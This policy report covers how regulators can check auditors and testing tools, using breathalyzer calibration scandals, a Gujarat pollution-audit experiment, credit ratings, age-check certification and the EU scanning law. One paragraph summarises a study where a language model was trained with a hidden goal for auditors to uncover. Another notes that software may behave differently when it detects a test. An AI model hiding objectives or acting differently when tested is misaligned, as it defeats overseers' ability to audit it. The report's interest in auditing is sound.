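A regulator can estimate how often auditors are wrong without knowing the correct verdict on every system. The simplest way is to have two auditors assess the same systems without conferring. If each gets 10% of verdicts wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of systems, so a regulator that sees 18% disagreement can estimate an error rate of about 10%.

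Comparing two auditors' results on the same systems underestimates their errors if both have the same blind spots. Agreement can also be uninformative when nearly every system passes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of systems at random would still agree about 90% of the time. The regulator should therefore include some systems in the comparison that it already suspects are bad.

Disagreement between auditors can also expose a vague rule. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, notes that New York lets auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In frontier AI, the choice of method can matter as much as the data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it did the analysis. Two competent evaluators with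 the same files might therefore have reported either hardly any change or a rate nearly three times as fast.

Planting known faults in a system is the closest a regulator can get to an answer key for checking an auditor's accuracy. A regulator could alter some copies of a hiring program to lower women's scores by a set amount, then mix them with unaltered copies. It could then count the auditor's misses (altered copies that pass) and false alarms (unaltered copies that fail). If an auditor tested the program on random scores, it would find no difference between the copies, and the regulator would immediately see that the audit didn't work.

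In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The test used only one planted fault, so it gives no useful error rate, but it suggests that restricting auditors' access can cause them to miss faults.

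Planting enough faults to estimate an auditor's miss rate precisely is expensive. If an auditor misses 5 of 20, the estimated rate is 25%, but the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, particularly if auditors learn what the regulator tends to plant. The results are most useful for comparing auditors and for removing those who miss obvious faults.

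New York could start soonest on the third method, repeating a sample of finished audits. The agency would pick audits at random after auditors submit them, obtain the original data and redo the calculations. If an auditor had made errors in one audit in ten, a random sample of 30 of its audits would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those with errors (1 − 0.9³⁰). Repeating the audits would catch wrong formulas, invented data and unexplained exclusions, but not a flaw in the official method itself, such as comparing scores at the median.

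Repeating an audit requires the first auditor's evidence, so the rule must make auditors keep that evidence and share it with whoever repeats the audit. To repeat the work in METR's report, a second evaluator would need to see what Anthropic redacted, under the same confidentiality terms. OpenAI could give two of its four assessors the same question and let both publish their answers.

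## Approving and inspecting breathalyzers in use

A breathalyzer is much easier to check than a hiring program, because a laboratory can test it on a sample with a known amount of alcohol. US government laboratories have tested breathalyzers this way for half a century, but courts in New Jersey and Massachusetts have still barred the results of tens of thousands of breath tests. Courts in both states accepted the basic science, and the problems came mostly from the public offices responsible for the machines.

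### From breath to blood

Alcohol in the blood passes into the air in the lungs, and breathalyzers use two main methods to measure it there. An infrared instrument shines light through a chamber of breath. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, absorbs certain wavelengths, so the more ethanol there is, the less light reaches the detector:

ln(*I*₀ / *I*) = *k* × *c* × *L*

Here *I*₀ is the light going in, *I* is the light coming out, *c* is the concentration of ethanol, *L* is the light's path length, and *k* is a constant for ethanol at that wavelength. A fuel cell instead oxidises the ethanol at an electrode, which produces a current proportional to the amount of ethanol.

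The Alcotest 9510, made by the German company Draeger, measures breath alcohol with both an infrared sensor and a fuel cell. According to the Massachusetts District Court's February 2017 ruling in *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, it takes its infrared reading at a wavelength of 9.5 microns so that it doesn't mistake acetone in the breath for alcohol. In Massachusetts the infrared reading is the official result, and the fuel cell is used to check it. If the two readings differ by more than a set limit, the machine should report an error instead of a result.

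The machine then converts breath to blood by assuming that a litre of blood holds as much alcohol as 2,100 litres of breath. Suppose a driver's breath contains 0.40 milligrams of alcohol per litre. Multiplying by 2,100 gives 840 milligrams per litre of blood, or 0.084 grams per 100 millilitres, which is over the usual US limit of 0.08. But the true ratio differs between people, and the same breath could come from drivers with quite different blood:

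| Driver's true ratio | Alcohol in the blood | Machine reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1800:1 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| 2000:1 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 2100:1 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 2400:1 | 0.096 | 0.084 |

For anyone with a ratio below 2000:1, this reading would be a false alarm. An expert for the Massachusetts drivers argued that 1800:1 is the right figure for people in general, which would mean breathalyzers generally read too high. The judge rejected this because nearly all forensic toxicologists disagree. Prosecutors cited studies that compared breath and blood from the same people and found that the breath test read at or below the true blood level for about 95% of them. The conversion therefore usually favours the driver. It disadvantages a small minority, but this matters only when their reading is near the limit.

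A legislature can avoid the conversion by setting a separate limit for alcohol in the breath, as England and Wales do.

Alcohol left in the mouth can also raise a reading, so police wait before testing, for at least 15 minutes in Massachusetts. Other chemicals are less of a concern. In one laboratory experiment, a defence expert added a chemical to a 0.076 alcohol solution, and the Alcotest read 0.08 without a warning. A leading toxicologist replied that, for several of the chemicals tested, anyone who had swallowed enough to affect the reading would need emergency care. The judge agreed that such cases would be extreme outliers.

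### Approval, calibration and tolerances

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes model specifications for breathalyzers and a list of products that meet them. NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017) traces the first standard to 1973 and the first list to 1974. After states lowered their drink-driving limits, NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices to Measure Breath Alcohol* (1993) updated the specifications in response. Laboratory tests now use alcohol concentrations of 0.020, 0.040, 0.080 and 0.160, as well as samples with no alcohol.

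A government laboratory in Massachusetts tests the machines. Its engineer Edward Conde, who has never worked for a manufacturer, told the court that he had tested about 800 machines and that most fail at first. He checks their accuracy and whether the result changes with acetone, the length and force of the breath, the supply voltage, the air temperature or vibration.

NHTSA examines hardware more closely than software. Its 2017 list renames two models because they came with a Bluetooth keyboard, but Conde tested a generic Alcotest 9510, not one loaded with the settings Massachusetts uses. The state's highest court had already warned that being on the list does not by itself prove a machine reliable. NHTSA moved the list online in 2017 to update it faster, but in June 2026 the newest list of evidential machines on its *Model Specifications* page was still from 2017.

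Each state decides which breathalyzers its police may use. In 2018 the Massachusetts Office of Alcohol Testing's *Approved Breath Testing Instruments* listed only the Alcotest 9510. Some states run their own trials before approving a machine. The Oklahoma Board of Tests' *Evaluation of evidential breath alcohol testing instruments* describes holding a machine's breath hose in the neck of a bottle of alcohol solution to see whether the machine detects alcohol in the surrounding air.

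Approval covers a model, so each machine also needs regular calibration. This requires a calibrating unit, which NHTSA (1997) describes as a source of ethanol vapour of known concentration. Massachusetts calibrates its machines every year and New Jersey every six months. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) sets out the procedure for New Jersey's older model, the Alcotest 7110:

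1. A state police coordinator fills four heated jars with solutions that should give readings of 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.16.
2. The jars warm up for an hour to 34°C, roughly the temperature of human breath.
3. The coordinator measures each jar with a separate thermometer whose accuracy is traceable to NIST, and stops if any jar is more than 0.2°C out.
4. The machine takes in vapour from the 0.10 jar and adjusts itself to read 0.10.
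5. The coordinator tests the 0.10 vapour three more times and each of the other three twice.

Many states also take two breath samples from each driver and reject the result if the readings are too far apart. This helps catch a badly blown sample or a burp that brings up alcohol from the stomach, but it can't reveal that a machine reads 7% too high for everybody, because both readings are off by the same percentage.

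| What the check compares | Typical tolerance |
|---|---|
| Machine and known sample | 0.005 or 5%, whichever is larger |
| Known solution and its label | 0.002 |
| Temperature of the jars in New Jersey | 0.2°C either side of 34°C |
| Infrared and fuel-cell readings in Massachusetts | About 0.008 |
| Two breath samples from one driver | Often 0.02 |

The tolerances matter most to drivers near the limit. The Massachusetts office estimated its total uncertainty at 7%, the sum of 5% for the system and 2% for the calibration gas. For a reading of 0.080, that gives a range of about 0.074 to 0.086, though the office's technical leader testified that it was 0.076 to 0.086. The judge was troubled that a driver whose true level was 0.076 could be convicted on a reported 0.08, and suggested letting defendants bring up the margin of error at trial. A buffer like those in age checks would be simpler.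 If the law required a reading of at least 0.086, a driver who was under 0.08 could not be convicted because of a 7% error.

### New Jersey: one skipped thermometer

The thermometer matters because warm liquid gives off more alcohol than cool liquid. If the jars are one degree too cold, their vapour contains about 7% less alcohol than it should. The coordinator still calibrates the machine as if the vapour were 0.10, so the machine reads about 7% too high for every driver from then on. A driver at 0.075 would read just over 0.080. The later checks won't reveal the mistake if all four jars are equally cold.

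In September 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a state police coordinator, with skipping the thermometer check on machines in three towns and certifying that he had done it. Dennis had calibrated machines in five counties over about seven years. Because the procedure did not require coordinators to write down the temperatures, the state could not show that he had measured them on any other occasion. This cast doubt on every machine he had calibrated, on which 20,667 people had given breath samples.

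The state argued that the thermometer was redundant because the machine had two other temperature probes and no other state using the Alcotest required this check. It also said ten things would have to go wrong at once to spoil a result, but a retired judge who heard the evidence found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger had made and calibrated both of the other probes, as well as the jars, so a mistake in its laboratory could have affected all of them. Thomas Brettell, the state scientist who wrote the procedure, had added the outside thermometer for that reason.

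The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in November 2018 and barred results from any machine calibrated without the thermometer. The state had to prove the method reliable, and it could not say how large the error might be. The court didn't find that any particular driver's reading was wrong, and the state may well have been right that most were accurate. The court also threw out the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty because of an Alcotest reading and had since died.

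More than 13,000 of the 20,667 cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order of the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019), which gave another retired judge the power to dismiss cases. The court's *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024) concerned a driver facing a tougher sentence because of a 2012 conviction. Prosecutors argued that Dennis could not have calibrated the machine used in 2012, because Zingis had never received a notice. But an inquiry found that the state had failed to identify everyone affected and had not notified all those it should have. The records eventually showed that Dennis had not calibrated the machine used on Zingis, but the prosecutors' reasoning could have kept a bad conviction in place for somebody the state had failed to notify.

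Prosecutors who want a tougher sentence based on a conviction from those years must now look up the earlier test and show the defendant whether Dennis had calibrated the machine. The court also ordered the state to publish its calibration records and a spreadsheet of breath tests with the names removed.

### Massachusetts: the withheld failures

Massachusetts began using the Alcotest 9510 breathalyzer in June 2011 and eventually had about 350 of the devices. The Office of Alcohol Testing, part of the state police crime laboratory, set up and calibrated them. Hundreds of drivers jointly challenged the test results, and Judge Robert Brennan heard ten days of evidence in early 2017.

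Brennan found the machine, its software and the 2100:1 ratio sound, but found fault with how the office calibrated the machines. Until September 2014 the office had no written procedure for the yearly calibration. Scientists filled in worksheets that left out basics such as how far off a reading could be before the machine failed, and the technical leader testified that staff learned this by "word of mouth around the lab". Brennan presumed that results from machines last certified before 14 September 2014 were unreliable, but let prosecutors try to prove otherwise for individual machines.

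That ruling relied on incomplete evidence. Brennan had ordered the office to hand over all its calibration worksheets, and it had produced 1,976, only 11 of which recorded a failure. Defence lawyers noticed that a freedom-of-information request had produced many more worksheets. *Application for Direct Appellate Review* (Hallinan, 2022) reproduces Brennan's second ruling, from January 2019, which records the state's admission that the office had intentionally withheld another 432 worksheets, all of them showing failures. Including these raises the failure rate from the 0.6% the court had seen to 18% (443 of 2,408).

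A failed calibration can show that the office caught a problem before returning the machine to the police, and doesn't mean that the machine had been giving drivers wrong results. But a judge deciding whether to trust the office needed to know that nearly one calibration in five had failed, and what the staff had done about it. A state investigation blamed an insular culture and found that the office often refused to give documents even to prosecutors without a court order. The state dismissed the technical leader.

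Prosecutors agreed to stop using the results in most drink-driving cases, and the two sides left it to Brennan to decide when the ban should end. Prosecutors wanted it to end on 31 August 2017, when they handed over the missing worksheets. The drivers wanted it to last until a national body had accredited the office. Brennan chose a point in between, and the excluded period eventually ran from 1 June 2011 to 18 April 2019.

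Police stopped Lindsay Hallinan at a checkpoint in October 2013. After a breathalyzer reading of 0.23, Hallinan admitted to the facts of a second offence. Brennan found that Hallinan would probably not have done so without the breath test but thought he lacked the authority to presume misconduct in every such case. The state's highest court established that presumption in 2023. Silvia (2023), in *Breath Test Litigation Update*, explains that people in Hallinan's position no longer have to connect the office's misconduct to their own test. They must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct. Hallinan met that standard, according to a legal update on the case, *Admissibility of Breath Test Results*.

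The state had agreed to pay for notices to more than 27,000 people. Not all of them will get a new trial, because police often have other evidence, such as slurred speech or a crash. Neither Massachusetts nor New Jersey appears to have published a count of reopened cases, so the public can't tell how many people the rulings have helped.

### Faults of the machine and faults of the office

Draeger also made a mistake in setting up its Massachusetts machines. The two sensors in each machine were supposed to agree to within 38 micrograms per litre of breath, which is about 0.008 after conversion to blood. Defence lawyers found 15 tests, out of 93,000 on record, in which the machine had reported a result despite a larger gap. Inspectors opened two of the machines involved and found the limit set at 60 micrograms, or about 0.013. By the time a Draeger manager testified, inspectors had checked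 90 machines and none had the right setting. Some were too lax and others too strict, which Draeger blamed on its programmers.

The wrong setting made some machines worse at detecting other chemicals, though it didn't change the alcohol reading. Nobody was well placed to catch the error, because the federal laboratory had tested a machine without the Massachusetts settings and the state office had no way to change that setting.

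| Fault | Who was responsible | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit on sensor disagreement | Draeger | Some machines reported results they should have rejected |
| No written calibration procedure | Massachusetts office | The state could not show that a given machine had been calibrated properly |
| Withheld worksheets | Massachusetts office | The judge assessed its work on misleading evidence |
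| Skipped thermometer check | New Jersey coordinator | Readings may have been off by an unknown amount |
| No record of temperatures | New Jersey's procedure | Doubt spread from three machines to all those the coordinator had calibrated |

Only one of these five faults was in the machine, and it affected few known results, so a better breathalyzer would not have prevented either scandal. That also makes it hard to say how much injustice there was. Hallinan's reading of 0.23 was nearly three times the limit, so an error of 7% would not have mattered. Excluding such a result may let a drunk driver escape conviction. The courts accepted that risk because the state, through its failures, had destroyed the evidence that could have separated good readings from bad ones.

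### Repairing the damage

Between them, the two states worked out a sequence that other regulators could use when a tool fails.

Massachusetts prosecutors suspended their use of breathalyzer results but kept the option of defending them in the most serious cases, such as drink-driving deaths. A reading is no more reliable when somebody has died, so this exception is defensible only if prosecutors must first prove that the particular machine was working.

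**Regulators should find and notify everyone affected.** New Jersey waited about a year to tell drivers and then worked from an incomplete list. Massachusetts published its notice in several languages and, on its page *Draeger Alcotest 9510 OUI cases*, offers a free lawyer to people who can't afford one. Regulators should also publish the affected serial numbers and dates so that people can check for themselves, and should never treat the lack of a notice as proof that somebody was unaffected.

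When a breathalyzer's calibration records are missing, its results should be presumed wrong. A driver can't prove that a machine was badly calibrated in 2013 if the office kept no proper record, so the office should bear the consequences.

**Use should resume only after an outside check.** Brennan set seven conditions for restoring use. Among them, the office had to apply for accreditation with a strong chance of success, publish the application, adopt proper rules for disclosing evidence, and train its staff in those rules. Brennan did not make the office wait until it was accredited, a ten-step process that only 22 measurement laboratories in the country had completed. That was a reasonable compromise for a tool that police use every night, and Brennan kept the power to bring back the ban if the office stopped pursuing accreditation. A school that has suspended an AI-text detector can wait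 until the outside check is finished.

### Inspecting AI tools that keep changing

In 2018 New Jersey's breathalyzers were still running the software version that the state's highest court had reviewed ten years earlier. The vendor of an age check or AI-text detector can replace its software every week without the customer noticing. A certificate for last month's version is then weak evidence of the current version's accuracy.

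| Control | What it would mean for an AI tool | Where current rules require it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test each version | An update must pass a test on unseen data, at the customer's own settings, before release | EU AI Act: a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification" |
| Hidden test cases | The regulator mixes cases with known answers into ordinary use | Neither the AI Act nor New York's hiring law requires this |
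| Logs | The tool records its version, threshold, score and result for each decision | EU AI Act: automatic event logs for high-risk systems |
| Fault reports | The vendor tells regulators and customers about serious errors by a deadline | EU AI Act: reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

The AI Act comes closest to a full set of controls, but its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring don't apply until December 2027. They also leave a gap for frequent updates, because if a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. New York requires a bias audit within the past year, no matter how often the vendor has changed the software since.

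Re-testing software takes less work than calibrating 350 machines by hand, since a computer can run thousands of stored faces or essays through a new version overnight. NIST accepts at most one entry per developer every four months, which is too infrequent for weekly updates, so a regulator that wants to check them needs its own automated test. The test should use each customer's settings, because a platform that lowers its age threshold can make a well-tested product unreliable, just as the wrong sensor limit did with a well-tested breathalyzer.

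Hidden test cases show whether the tool still works in service. Breathalyzers can be tested openly, but software can behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Suppose a face scan normally misses 2% of 15-year-olds, and the regulator submits 300 hidden cases of that age each week. It should expect about six misses. If it investigates whenever there are 12 or more, it will investigate needlessly about once a year. If an update raises the miss rate to 6%, the regulator has about a 95% chance of noticing within a week.

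Frequent inspections also limit how many decisions come into doubt when a tool fails. A platform that scans 10,000 faces a day must reconsider 70,000 results if the tool fails for a week, and 1.8 million if it fails for six months, New Jersey's inspection interval for breathalyzers. Logs that show which version handled which user reduce the number further.

Keeping logs can conflict with privacy, since many age-check suppliers promise to delete the selfie. Suppliers can still keep the version, the threshold, the estimated age and the number of attempts, and ask affected users to take a new check after a fault. The law should also require vendors to report failed tests, including those they fixed before release. The Massachusetts office's 432 missing worksheets recorded failures of this sort, and were discovered only because defence lawyers compared two sets of documents.

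## Keeping testers and regulators independent of vendors

The Massachusetts office that withheld 432 failed calibrations was a government laboratory with nothing to sell. A tester that depends on vendors' fees has an added financial reason to leave out failures. Vendor capture happens when the sellers of a tool shape the rule, the standard or the test in their own favour. It doesn't require bribery or bad faith. A regulator that knows little about face scans will naturally ask the people who build them, and they will tend to describe the problem as one their product solves.

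### How vendors gain influence

Regulators often lack in-house expertise. Ofcom and the UK's privacy regulator commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, which also certifies age-check products, to research how to measure age checks. When Ofcom said there was too little evidence to set numerical standards, the scheme cited its own report to argue that the evidence was sufficient. It may have been right. But the scheme also ran Australia's trial of age checks, and a regulator that relies on one organisation for research, trials and certificates has no independent check on that organisation's work.

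Vendors also help write technical standards. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) is the trade body for companies that sell age checks. In a response to a British government consultation, AVPA (2026) said it was working with the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, on a new standard for parental consent. It also asked the government to base minimum levels of age assurance on an existing standard in the same series.

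Independent validation requires a tester whom the vendor neither pays nor controls. AVPA's response mentions its own certification scheme. Such a scheme can hold members to a privacy code, but it isn't independent validation, because vendors may pay or control the certifier.

Some vendors lobby for the rules that depend on their tools. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) says it is neutral on whether social media should have a minimum age, but it favours age restrictions for adult content and AI chatbots.

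Finally, a tool can become too embedded to replace. In 2018, while Massachusetts prosecutors were keeping breath tests out of most drink-driving cases, the disputed model was still the only breathalyzer on the state's approved list.

### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which have had to buy yearly pollution audits since 1996. The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its auditor, and a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

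In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a different system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
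4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the old system. The table shows the results for airborne particles.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
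| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where it was assigned and paid from the pool. The improvement therefore can't have come only from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

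Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but this result is weaker. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants in the old system also affect the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine.

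The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay was tied to accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers.

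The method should transfer well to age checks and watermark detectors, where a second tester can repeat the measurement. It is less suited to frontier AI, where assessors must make judgements and depend on the company for access.

### Credit ratings and the "regulatory licence"

Credit ratings show how reliance on private certificates can spread from one rule to many over decades. A rating is a company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. According to the Cato Institute, investors were already buying Moody's ratings before US regulators first used them in 1931, in a rule on when national banks had to write down their bonds. In the 1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Demos, a think tank, describes how banks, insurers and pension funds all came under rules that relied on these ratings.

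Many institutions could now legally buy a bond only if it had a good rating. According to the Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*, the agencies took advantage of this by charging bond issuers instead of the investors who used the ratings. Issuers then used the competition between agencies to get lower standards, a practice called ratings shopping.

The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this legal power a "regulatory licence", an idea associated with his 1999 paper *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*. In an ordinary market, a rating agency that is often wrong loses its reputation and then its customers. But if a rule requires a rating, an issuer is paying for permission to sell, and an inaccurate rating gives the same permission as an accurate one, so the agency can stay profitable even if its opinions are worth little.

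One objection is that investors paid for ratings before any rule required them, so the licence can't be the whole explanation. Who pays for the ratings seems to matter separately. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake.

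If regulators stop relying on credit ratings, they need something to replace them. A bank that judges the risk of its own bonds has a reason to judge them safe. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the reforms failed because regulators thwarted Congress's intent. Regulators with no good substitute would also have been slow to give ratings up. A government should therefore plan how it would replace a certificate before making one compulsory.

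### A certificate as a legal defence

Age-check certificates could become a regulatory licence too. In June 2025 AVPA's director, Iain Corby, said that using a certified product "should be defined as sufficient defence to lawsuits and enforcement action", according to Biometric Update's *AVPA laud findings from age assurance tech trial*. In its 2026 response, AVPA asked that platforms be required to use certified suppliers to meet their duties. If a government granted both requests, a platform would have to use a certified product, and doing so would protect it from lawsuits and enforcement. It would have little reason to pay more for a product that makes fewer mistakes.

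Corby was arguing against laws that make suppliers keep personal data. If the certificate is enough to prove that a supplier did its job, the supplier doesn't need to store anyone's selfie as evidence. That is a benefit, but it doesn't require a legal shield. AVPA itself now says platforms should keep auditable evidence of their decisions without retaining personal data.

Some of AVPA's other requests would make weak products harder to sell, which would benefit both the public and vendors with good products. AVPA wants independent bodies, not vendors, to measure accuracy, with separate results by age, gender and ethnicity. It also wants independent auditors to check how platforms use the tools. Biometric Update's *'Highly effective age assurance' poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* reports that the group had earlier pressed Ofcom for numerical benchmarks for age checks.

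A regulator still has to read the requests closely. AVPA calls a wrongly blocked adult a "false positive", the opposite of NIST's usage, so a rule that capped "false positives" without defining them might limit the wrong error. AVPA also told Ofcom that checks based on an email address were highly effective. In support, it said that the Age Check Certification Scheme had certified one, and linked to the certifier's registry. A certificate shows that a product met the certifier's standard, which may differ from Ofcom's.

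AVPA also calls the technology available to Australian platforms "proven". AVPA is right that many platforms failed to use it, but software that passed 73% of 15-year-olds in the government's trial had not been proven to work for an age limit of 16.

A narrower defence would be reasonable, in which a certificate counts as evidence that a platform chose its tool with care, but only for the version, settings and period it covers. The defence should end once the platform's own data or a regulator's warning shows that the tool is failing. It shouldn't cover how the platform uses the tool, so a platform that allows ten attempts at a face scan would still have to defend that choice.

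### Lobbying for a law on scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services to scan for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children. Critics call it Chat Control. One prominent supporter was Thorn, an American nonprofit that sells a scanning tool called Safer. Fortune (2023) explains that Safer finds known images by comparing their hashes with a database and uses AI to identify new ones.

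*The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance* quotes a letter in which the EU commissioner responsible told Thorn that it had helped provide "evidence that has served as the basis to draft this proposal". The same investigation reports that the US Department of Homeland Security had spent $4.3 million on Thorn's software since 2018. Thorn was in the EU's lobbying register as a charity. In October 2023, a European Parliament committee asked the Parliament's research service to map the companies involved in preparing the law, with special attention to Thorn (EPRS, 2023).

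Thorn replied that it makes no profit from selling Safer and still relies on donations, Fortune reported. Even so, a duty to scan would bring it more customers and revenue, which lawmakers should know when they weigh its advice. The letter shows that the Commission used Thorn's evidence, but not that Thorn decided what the law would say, so the digital rights group EDRi went too far in calling the law "the product of the lobby of private corporations and law enforcement".

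Error rates for scanning software have been hard to establish. Thorn's *Protecting Children from Sexual Abuse* (2022), a position paper that welcomes compulsory scanning, gives no accuracy figure. According to *EU backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws* (2024), a separate Thorn policy paper says that each company running such software decides how accurate it should be. A law that requires scanning without limiting errors therefore leaves the number of false alarms to each company. ECLAG (2025), a coalition that campaigns for the law, lists as a myth the claim that scanning for new material will produce many false positives.

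The commissioner has acknowledged that police found at most 25% of the reported communications criminally relevant, but that figure doesn't disprove a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes the law, cites it in calling an accuracy of 99.9% "totally unrealistic", and concludes that 75% are false positives, not 0.1%. His 75% is a share of the reported communications, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of harmless material that a tool flags. Suppose a tool scans 3 million images, of which 1,000 are illegal. If it catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000, it raises about 3,000 false alarms, and only 25% of its flags are correct.

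In its position paper, Thorn asks for experts to validate detection tools, which is welcome. However, it asks only that the technical experts be independent of "service providers" (the companies that would have to scan), not of the organisations that make the tools. Thorn also wants partner organisations, which could include toolmakers, to be able to request access to the EU's planned databases for detecting abuse material. Better data could improve detection, but if only some vendors get it, they gain an advantage over their rivals.

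Supporters of compulsory scanning have not got the law they wanted. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and are discussing a permanent legal basis for voluntary scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament insists on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, while the Commission and national governments disagree. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. At the start of December, negotiators still hadn't settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming. Hash matching can't find either of these, and classifier errors matter most there.

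### What vendors get right

Vendors usually know more than anyone else about how their tools fail. AVPA argues that drawn-on moustaches get too much attention and that AI-generated video fed directly into the system is a more serious threat to face scans. It is helping to develop tests for such attacks in a British-Swiss research project. A regulator that refused to talk to vendors would probably learn about these attacks late.

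AVPA also opposes treating Apple's device-level age signal as sufficient. That position would protect its members' sales from a competitor, but it has merit because borrowed phones are a real weakness of such checks.

A small vendor has to recover the cost of certification from fewer sales, so a demanding test can leave the market to a few large companies. Open standards can help newcomers by specifying what to build. AVPA supports systems that let several platforms reuse one age check, and cites a price of a third of a US cent for each reuse. If such systems work with many vendors, platforms can switch vendors more easily. But established vendors can write a standard around features they already have, so the regulator should publish drafts and invite objections from companies that aren't on the drafting committee.

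### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned testers | Vendors shopping for a lenient tester | Delays if few testers are qualified |
| Pooled fees | A tester depending on one vendor's money | A levy and somebody to run it |
| Repeat checks | Careless or invented results | More testing |
| Publicly owned test data, kept secret | Vendors training on the test | New data every year or so |
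| Disclosure of interests | Advice from people with a hidden stake | Paperwork, and the bias may remain |
| Expiry dates | Old approvals outliving their evidence | Gaps if renewal is late |
| More than one supplier | Dependence on one product | More products to test and connect |

The first three should be used together, as they were in Gujarat. Pooling can also make testing cheaper. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of NIST's twelve groups takes 3,600 teenagers, and the same teenagers can try every product. If each costs £30 to recruit, recruitment for a shared test costs £108,000, whereas ten vendors running separate tests would spend ten times that. Spread over 50 million age checks, the shared cost is about 0.2p per check, or 2% of the 10p price that AVPA cites from a British government assessment. The £30 and the 50 million are invented, and staff would cost extra. Money raised for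 the Gujarat experiment paid for its pool, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would accept a levy.

Repeat checks don't have to cover everything. If a tester gains *g* by shading a result, faces a chance *q* of a repeat check that would expose it, and then loses *L*, honesty pays when

*q* × *L* > *g*

At Gujarat's 20% rate of repeat checks, the loss from being caught has to be more than five times the gain from inventing a result to deter a tester. A tester who routinely invents results is also unlikely to escape detection for long, because the chance of at least one repeat check over 15 audits is 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

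Secret test data can be unfair to vendors, because a vendor that fails can't check whether the answer key was wrong. The regulator can let an outside reviewer inspect disputed cases, and can publish each batch of data after retiring it.

Disclosure takes little enough effort to require from everyone who advises on a rule. It should cover sales, funding and certification work, since readers could learn nothing about Thorn's customers from its registration as a charity. The EU Ombudsman also objected to the Commission withholding Thorn's policy papers, but the Ombudsman's finding wasn't binding.

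The EU's temporary rules on voluntary scanning show the difficulty with expiry dates. They lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July governments voted 25 to one, with one abstention, to restore them until April 2028 (Kiorri, 2026, *Why is Chat Control one of the EU's biggest digital rights fights*). Before the lapse, Thorn (2026) joined more than 240 organisations in condemning the coming gap. Thorn's 2022 paper supports their concern, citing a 58% fall in reports when services stopped scanning for most of 2021. A fall in reports leaves investigators with fewer leads, though it doesn't mean that abuse has increased.

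An expiry date is most useful if renewal requires new evidence. When the European Commission reports on the temporary rules, it has to consider whether scanning technology has become more accurate, but it relies on data from providers and national governments. An independent test, due several months before the deadline, would give lawmakers better evidence before they vote. For most tools, the approval of each version should expire sooner than the law, so that one bad product can lose its approval without the others being shut down.

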